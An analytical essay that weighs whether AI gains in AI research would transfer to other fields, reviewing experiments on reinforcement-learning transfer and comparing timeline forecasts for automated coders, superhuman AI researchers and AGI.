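People need far less practice than AI does, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person might avoid most of these difficulties. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on *r*, defends this view in Transformer's article. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the driving data that the self-driving car company Waymo needed, so much more efficient learning is possible. Davidson expects automated researchers to quickly discover how to achieve this, and they could do most of the work in digital environments. If an AI quickly learned to practise law, play Pokémon and predict which drugs will work, its method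 of learning would probably work in other fields too. A small sample of tasks from people might be enough to confirm this.

Reed answers that no learner, however efficient, can learn from data that don't exist, and that automated researchers would need a varied set of real problems to judge which of two learning algorithms was better.

The missing-data objection applies to an AI that has to know everything before its release, but not to one that can learn afterwards. A newly hired negotiator doesn't know every seller's lowest price either. Suppose an AI knows only that all sellers of the part have the same minimum price, somewhere from $91 to $130. It can offer a price in the middle, see whether the seller accepts, and rule out half of the range. By repeating this, it can find the minimum to the nearest dollar in at most six offers. If each negotiation takes two weeks, the AI will learn the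 minimum within three months, which it couldn't have learned from a million simulated deals. Copies that negotiated with different sellers at the same time and shared their results would need less time.

So Reed is probably right that AI would need contact with the real world, but an efficient learner might need only a few months of it in a few companies, rather than having to wait for AI to spread through the whole economy. Some fields would be slow for any learner. Medical researchers have to wait years to find out whether a treatment prevents dementia, and a campaign strategist gets only one presidential election every four years.

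Reed's doubt about judging learning algorithms is harder to resolve. An AI company can test an algorithm on many unfamiliar problems, including new games, invented programming languages and textbooks on subjects it has kept out of a model's training. An algorithm that learned quickly in all of these would be promising. Reed points out that human learning evolved on a varied set of real problems. But, as Byrnes argues, those problems didn't include farming or physics, and people learned both. The test problems therefore don't have to include every field where the algorithm will be useful, but nobody knows how varied they have to be. Digital problems usually give quick feedback under fixed rules, so an algorithm chosen for its success on them might learn badly from an election campaign, where feedback is slow and hard to interpret.

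One early experiment gives the reply some support by showing that skill at learning can spread beyond the subject in which a model practised it, though apparently not to everything. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to teach themselves from textbooks in order to prove theorems. The models also got better at finding information and at learning and applying knowledge in complicated new contexts. But all of them got worse than the original model at carrying out prescribed procedures, perhaps because writing proofs doesn't reward close attention to operational details.

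### Data as the bottleneck

The shortage of data might slow AI research itself. Reed told Transformer that researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, and that some of the necessary data would have to come from studies nobody has done yet. He imagines every employee of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and that the first attempt to use it would fail. Many small delays like this could make an intelligence explosion take several years longer.

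Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He says a shortage of human experts severely limits how fast anyone can build them. For example, his company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing these environments requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the supply of such people is limited. McIntyre sells environments, so he has a reason to emphasise the difficulty of making them, but he also has direct experience of the problem. Patel, who expects AI to master AI research soon, has nonetheless said that models will need vast records of experts at work in every field.

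According to Transformer, companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data to overcome the shortage. Davidson expects the market to succeed. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data, which AI generates, to ease the problem. Such data has already worked well in mathematics.

Money and synthetic data should help most where someone only has to record what experts already know, or where a program can check the result. They would help less with a question that no expert can answer. But AI companies already have customers in law, medicine and finance, so they aren't isolated in the way Reed assumes. They can learn from how those customers use their models if the customers agree to share the data. The companies could collect this data throughout an intelligence explosion rather than starting after it.

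### Experiments on transfer

Researchers have tested how far training on one kind of task carries over to others. They have mostly used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and the training rewards its better attempts.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after this training. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 percentage points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 points on tasks that depend on knowledge of fields such as law, finance and medicine.

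The 18 models differed in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems in either mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. None improved significantly overall outside its own field, and the mathematics and code copies got worse there. During the mathematics training, the gap between the gains in mathematics and the gains elsewhere widened, then levelled off. Surprisingly, training on knowledge-heavy subjects did improve mathematics.

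*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of problem. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on other kinds of problem. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables mainly when they were trained on those tasks directly. Models see a lot of mathematics, code and science in their initial training, so Cheng and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has, and that a model needs direct practice to learn skills it mostly lacks.

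One example is the zebra puzzle, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. Among models with 7 billion parameters, those trained mostly on mathematics and science scored at most 1 per cent, while Cheng and colleagues' model, which was trained on these puzzles, scored 39 per cent. They also found that specialising can weaken other skills. A model trained mainly on harder mathematics problems improved from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent on a difficult competition but fell from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent on a test of simple programming.

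If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, what a model practises matters less. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that, for mathematics and code, practice on ordinary chat prompts helped nearly as much as practice on mathematics. An AI that practised only AI research might therefore get better at using what it had read about medicine. But this wouldn't help much with the skills Reed has in mind, since hardly anyone has written down the steps.

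Other experiments found more transfer:

- *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters practised algorithmic tasks and improved by 29.1 per cent in algebra and 22.3 per cent in geometry.
- In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model learned to use code while solving mathematics problems. It then also did better on questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy, apparently because it had learned when a tool would help.
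- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a minimum accuracy that a model should reach in each field. Practice in mathematics raised this minimum by 25.9 points for general reasoning. Writing database queries had much less to do with the other fields.

The results also conflict. Hu and colleagues found that practice in mathematics improved coding, whereas *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it often made coding worse. Some apparent failures of transfer may not be failures of reasoning. In the second study, after practicing on code, one model answered other questions in a format that the grading program couldn't read. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* still described the extent of transfer as "actively debated".

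*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes the experiment closest to automated AI research, in which the model Kimi K2.7 Code was trained on 1,700 long tasks that it carried out by itself on a computer. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on six outside benchmarks. One of these consists of 20 software projects that take many hours. The model completed 5 of them after training, up from 1, though it had never practised anything so long. With so few projects, part of that rise could be luck. The gains suggest that skill at long tasks can extend to longer ones, but that is a much smaller step than extending from coding to negotiating.

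Nobody has yet tested whether training on AI research itself improves ability in medicine or politics. Most of these experiments used small models and short problems with a single correct answer, which give little practice in designing experiments or abandoning a bad approach. Those skills might transfer better than skill at competition mathematics. All the experiments used existing learning methods, so they can't rule out that AI will invent a better one. But they make it unlikely that more training on code and mathematics would automatically produce broad ability.

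### If the gains stay inside AI research

An intelligence explosion confined to AI research could still change a great deal outside it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. They assume that the first AI to match the best people will take 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person's brain uses in learning, and they guess that software could then improve by another factor of ten million beyond the brain's efficiency. They stress that these figures are very uncertain.

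This is efficiency in the use of computing power, not sample efficiency, so it wouldn't reduce the number of real negotiations an AI had to learn from. But the company could run far more copies of its models on everything they already did well, including programming and mathematics. That would probably also include finding security flaws in other people's software, which is similar work with a clear test of success.

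Davidson and colleagues think that such an explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. The developer with the most chips and the best algorithms would improve fastest and might pull very far ahead, even if none of its AIs were good at politics.

The gains might not stay confined to AI research for long. AI research is the field most likely to produce a more efficient learner, which would make every other field easier to enter. A company could also use its income from software to pay for data. Reed suggests that AI companies may take over industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves, because that is the surest way to get the data. If so, organisations with detailed records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise. He also thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to companies' internal use of AI. That doesn't follow if an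 explosion confined to AI research could give one company a lot of power.

Chip design would probably be one of the next fields to benefit. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate it later than software, for reasons much like Reed's. Chip experts pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, mostly outside AI companies, and have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Putting a new technology into production takes many months, and building a new factory takes years.

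Better chips would strengthen the feedback loop, however. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, Davidson and colleagues give very rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate: about 50 per cent if AI automates only software research, about 75 per cent if it also automates research on chip technology, and about 90 per cent if AI and robots build the chips too. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in a rapid burst, and then progress slows. A second acceleration, through chips and factories, starts slowly some time later and eventually becomes extremely fast. Other companies and governments would have time to respond between the two, but they would start well behind the company that had gone through the first.

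## How each answer changes timeline forecasts

A forecast of when an intelligence explosion might begin depends on which abilities AI has to acquire first. If narrow superhuman performance is enough, forecasters can extend the trends in AI coding and research performance to the point where AI can do this work without people. If general adaptive reasoning is also necessary, they must also estimate when AI will acquire it, and the explosion can't begin before the later of the two dates.

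### The later of two dates

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50 per cent chance of having all the necessary narrow skills by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance of having general adaptive reasoning by then. If the two are independent, the chance of having both by 2030 is 25 per cent. If each chance rises to 70 per cent by 2035, the chance of both rises to 49 per cent. Requiring both therefore moves the forecaster's median, the date by which an explosion is as likely as not, from 2030 to about 2035.

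The two are probably not independent, though, because the same larger models and better training methods might produce both. If they always arrived together, the chance of having both by 2030 would be 50 per cent, and the extra requirement would not change the forecast.

Narrow skill could also bring general reasoning forward by speeding up the research that leads to it. Suppose people would need another twelve years to work out how to build a system with general adaptive reasoning. If AI doubles the speed of their research from today, they need six years, and if it makes the research five times as fast, they need 2.4. If the fivefold speed-up starts two years from now, the remaining ten years' worth of work takes two more years, so they finish in four.

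A speed-up like this makes it less important to know how hard the remaining problem is. If one forecaster thinks the problem would take people 10 years to solve and another thinks 40, they disagree by 30 years. A fivefold speed-up would reduce that disagreement to six years.

But the speed-up has to apply to the right research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is about well-specified tasks. If half of the twelve years were spent on thinking that AI couldn't help with, a fivefold speed-up of the rest would only cut the total to 7.2 years. The twelve-year estimate could also be wrong. If researchers are pursuing an approach that can't work, AI will help them exhaust it sooner, but they will then have to find another.

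### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts based on trends in coding and research. It uses these milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. Roughly, the company would rather have only the AI than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.
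- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.
- A *superintelligence* is much better than the best people at virtually all of those tasks.

An automated coder could speed up AI research a great deal while people still chose the experiments. With a superhuman AI researcher, a company could sustain the research without people, though progress would keep accelerating only if *r* were above 1. A top-expert-dominating AI would mean that the gains had spread beyond AI research. The milestones therefore match the three questions fairly well, except that a superhuman AI researcher is narrow only in that it works in one field. It has to do everything that AI research requires, including giving up failed theories.

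To forecast the automated coder, the team used to rely on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simplest version, with Kokotajlo's estimates, goes like this:

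1. AI currently makes engineers 2 times as fast. Subtracting 1, so that no help counts as zero, leaves a gain of 1.
2. This gain doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, or a gain of 19.
4. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The target speed-up has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. In the team's full model it is 32 times rather than 20, which delays the automated coder by less than four months. A doubling time of three and a half months instead of five would bring the automated coder forward by about six months. But if an AI also needs an ability that doesn't show up in coding speed, we can't use this calculation to predict when it will have that ability.

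The starting point is also uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April gave an average of 4 times. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 times is a judgement between these results.

By combining this method with others, the three forecasters reached these dates for the automated coder, assuming that developers go as fast as they can:

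| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts nearly agree on the earliest dates, but their latest dates are forty years apart. Someone who thinks current methods might lack something essential would want a long tail like Lifland's, even for a milestone that only involves coding.

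### Research judgement and the next step

An automated coder can write and run any experiment, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. The AI Futures Project therefore treats research judgement, which it calls research taste, as a major part of the step from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher. Its model compares AI's research taste with that of human researchers, and AI's taste improves in the model as AI progresses.

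In their 2025 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an automated coder would make AI research about 5 times as fast and a superhuman AI researcher about 25 times as fast. They thought going from the first to the second would most likely take people about four years without AI. With research sped up 5 to 25 times, those four years would shrink to between about two and ten months. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher was the end of 2028, about a year after his median for the automated coder.

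METR's assessment of Anthropic then greatly changed the team's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

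They take METR's figures to mean that AI is making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
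| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the results that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on data from one company, including its employees' opinions of their own productivity. But several leave out further acceleration from automation, and including it would make the forecast dates earlier.

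The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. A straight line through them reaches 100 per cent in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, would pass 90 per cent by February 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates the company's data to near full automation by the end of 2027. We can't tell from any of these curves whether the last few per cent will be much harder than the rest.

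The February 2027 estimate rests on fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulated futures, because before METR's report even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. If that chance was so low because one of the model's assumptions was wrong, the remaining futures may share the same mistake. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the simulations have to match a smaller speed-up in May as well.

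In the median surviving simulation, AI's research judgement already matched a median human researcher's in September. That is hard to reconcile with the performance of Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which gave up their main ideas within hours and wrote papers that experts clearly rejected. The agents ran on older models than the best ones inside Anthropic, so the simulation and the agent results could both be right. But if AI's judgement is much worse than in the simulations, the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive later than February.

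In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that even most of the people who worry most about these risks still expect the extreme ones to be a few years away.

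### A forecast that has moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot, and not always in the same direction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they considered most likely, but their median forecasts were already somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the team's previous model, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) gives the resulting dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

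By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The team has also compared reality with its original scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75. At 65 per cent, the scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027. By November, the team thought AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons measure different things, so benchmark scores could have lagged while AI became useful to researchers sooner than expected.

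It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes. But if a few months of new data can move a forecast by years, the next measurement could easily move it again.

### Which tasks to extrapolate from

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that these forecasts start from the wrong data. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, he says, because a program has to be able to score them. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

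Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds a large difference between kinds of task, but draws a different conclusion from it. On software tasks that are easy to check, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time seems to be about 20 times that on METR's tasks, while the author had expected about 4 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third of that on METR's tasks.

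Together, these figures imply that AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the tasks that are easiest to check than on ordinary company work. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR found for recent years, the horizon on ordinary work would take about two years to grow that much. So a forecaster who extrapolates from easily checked tasks could expect AI to reach a given level about two years earlier than a forecaster who extrapolates from ordinary work would, even if they agree about everything else.

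They would disagree more if the gap is growing. Naam says it is, while the Redwood post reports no rapid growth in the gap between METR's tasks and company work. Differences in method could explain part of this, since AI progress can look faster when measured at a 50 per cent success rate than at 80 per cent. If AI's performance on ordinary work keeps falling further behind, that would be good evidence that such work requires something that practice on easily checked tasks doesn't provide.

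The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that AI's time horizon has recently been growing about tenfold a year, and concludes that at least one of three things must be true: AI can reach the top of the benchmarks without general intelligence, the growth will soon slow, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The author's median timeline is about three years. Someone who thinks general adaptive reasoning is a separate ability can accept the whole trend and choose the first alternative.

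### Forecasts that require broad ability

Other forecasts are about when AI will be able to do nearly everything, with or without an intelligence explosion. Their dates are mostly later, partly because their definitions differ.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and also asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Multiplying the 80 per cent chance by the experts' 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2050 in that case suggests roughly a 40 per cent chance overall, so their overall median is later than 2050.

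The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that could run all of AI research but was a mediocre negotiator wouldn't qualify. AGI therefore arrives only when AI has mastered the last of hundreds of occupations. If there were 100 such occupations and AI had an independent 99 per cent chance of mastering each by some year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of mastering them all by then. Real occupations overlap a great deal, so the actual chance would be higher, though less so if Reed is right that AI has to practise most fields separately.

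But the definition can't explain most of the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's forecast. A top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the *top* experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as hard in most fields. The project gives such an AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The two groups must disagree about how fast AI will progress, how much it will speed up its own development, or how quickly its skills will spread. The institute's survey also took place about six months before METR's report.

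Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions about AGI. In late July 2026, its list of questions showed these dates:

| Question | Date | What a single system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play |
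| First general AI system | October 2032 | Pass a long, adversarial conversation test, answer expert-level questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

Neither question involves AI research. A company could meet the weaker definition by training a single system on each kind of test, without showing that it could revise a theory. The stronger definition requires the system to control a robot that can assemble a model car, but an AI could transform AI research without this ability. The four years between the two dates are therefore a poor estimate of how long AI would take to get from narrow skill to general adaptive reasoning.

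Some older forecasts did not specify which abilities AI would need. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power needed to match the training of a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and arrived at a median of 2050. This method works only if enough computing power eventually produces every ability a brain has. If general adaptive reasoning depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the computing power could be available for years before anyone knows how to use it.

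### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes a better coding assistant, then takes over whole parts of AI research, and eventually does all of it. Their predictions about what happens after that diverged.

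Many of them divided research along lines similar to those in this dispute. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. A doctoral student argued that nobody can identify a field-changing idea in advance, and doubted that current language models could come up with one. A professor thought that, with enough computing power, a huge search through possible settings and training choices could do the work of a doctoral student.

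One company researcher proposed a "bootstrapping level", a threshold of ability beyond which AI can improve without people. The researcher's simple test was whether a model could evaluate and rank its own answers. If it could, human time would no longer limit progress. This requires less than general adaptive reasoning, because a model might rank answers well without detecting that they all rest on the same mistake.

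The same researcher thought AI might be only five doublings away from tasks that take people 40 hours, which implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter. In *Import AI 455*, the newsletter issue that contains his essay on automating research, Clark gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. More than three of the five doublings had therefore happened within months. This is strong support for forecasts based on task length, though it doesn't settle the doctoral student's objection about ideas.

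In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while those at universities were more likely to expect major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress firsthand, but the companies also attract believers and need to impress investors. Academics said their own culture rewards scepticism. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so we can't infer from the interviews how common each view is.

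METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a small 2025 pilot in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would contain as much growth in *effective compute* as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

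The experts' median probability of a coming acceleration was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8. When they imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would have been weak evidence to them, because many expected AI to achieve those scores anyway. So the superforecasters, at least, thought success on long, open-ended work was much better evidence of an acceleration than success on short, well-defined tasks.

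METR later found that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, which doesn't meet the pilot's condition. At that pace, two years would bring only four years' worth of progress. The two-year period must also begin by the end of 2026 to end before 2029, so the pace would have to rise well above double during it to average three times the old pace.

The pilot's two groups also disagreed widely about spreading. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as a doubling of the world's energy use in a year, a median chance below 0.5 per cent, while the experts' medians were all above 18 per cent. The gap remained even when both groups were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention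 to limit the effects. The exact figures aren't reliable with so few participants, but the disagreement is too large to be explained only by who took part.

### Dates for automated research

Clark thinks there is a more than 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He doesn't expect this in 2026, but thinks a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, as a proof of concept. A leading model would be harder because it costs far more and takes many very skilled people to build.

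Since he thinks ordinary engineering could keep the loop going, his forecast doesn't depend on AI having general adaptive reasoning from the start. But he also thinks that if current trends continue, AI might become creative enough to have radical new ideas, which would speed up later progress.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an internal goal in October 2025 and said the company might fail completely to achieve it, according to HotNews.ro. OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September 2026, the month it had targeted. But the intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, and the 2028 goal presumably requires far more research judgement, so meeting the first target is only modest evidence that OpenAI will meet the second.

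Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI, its term for systems with very broad abilities, could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written well before METR's report, defines the prediction more precisely and gives it about a 6 per cent chance. Companies' dates are also different from independent forecasts, because a target can attract investors and recruits even if the people who set it think they're unlikely to meet it.

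### Which forecasts rest on which answer

Many forecasters don't say whether they think general adaptive reasoning is necessary for an intelligence explosion. The table matches each of their forecasts to the answer it requires, or comes closest to requiring.

| Question | Answer behind the forecast | Forecast | Has the forecaster stated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Skill at coding is enough to transform the work | Automated coder by November 2027, January 2029 or January 2030 (Lifland and colleagues, August) | Yes, the milestone only covers coding |
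| Starting | AI can make research several times faster | Threefold acceleration before 2029: 20% for experts, 8% for superforecasters (METR's pilot) | No, and participants differed on whether it implies AGI |
| Sustaining | Ordinary engineering can keep the loop going | More than 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Yes |
| Sustaining | Research judgement keeps improving along with other abilities | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November) | Yes, in the model |
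| Sustaining | Runaway progress needs a major new concept | Diminishing returns continue without one (Naam) | Yes |
| Sustaining | Unclear | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | No |
| Spreading | Skills carry over quickly from AI research | 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues, November) | Yes, in the 2025 takeoff forecast |
| Spreading | One system can pass a fixed set of varied tests | August 2028 and October 2032 (Metaculus) | No |
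| Spreading | AI can master every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | No, the definition leaves the route open |
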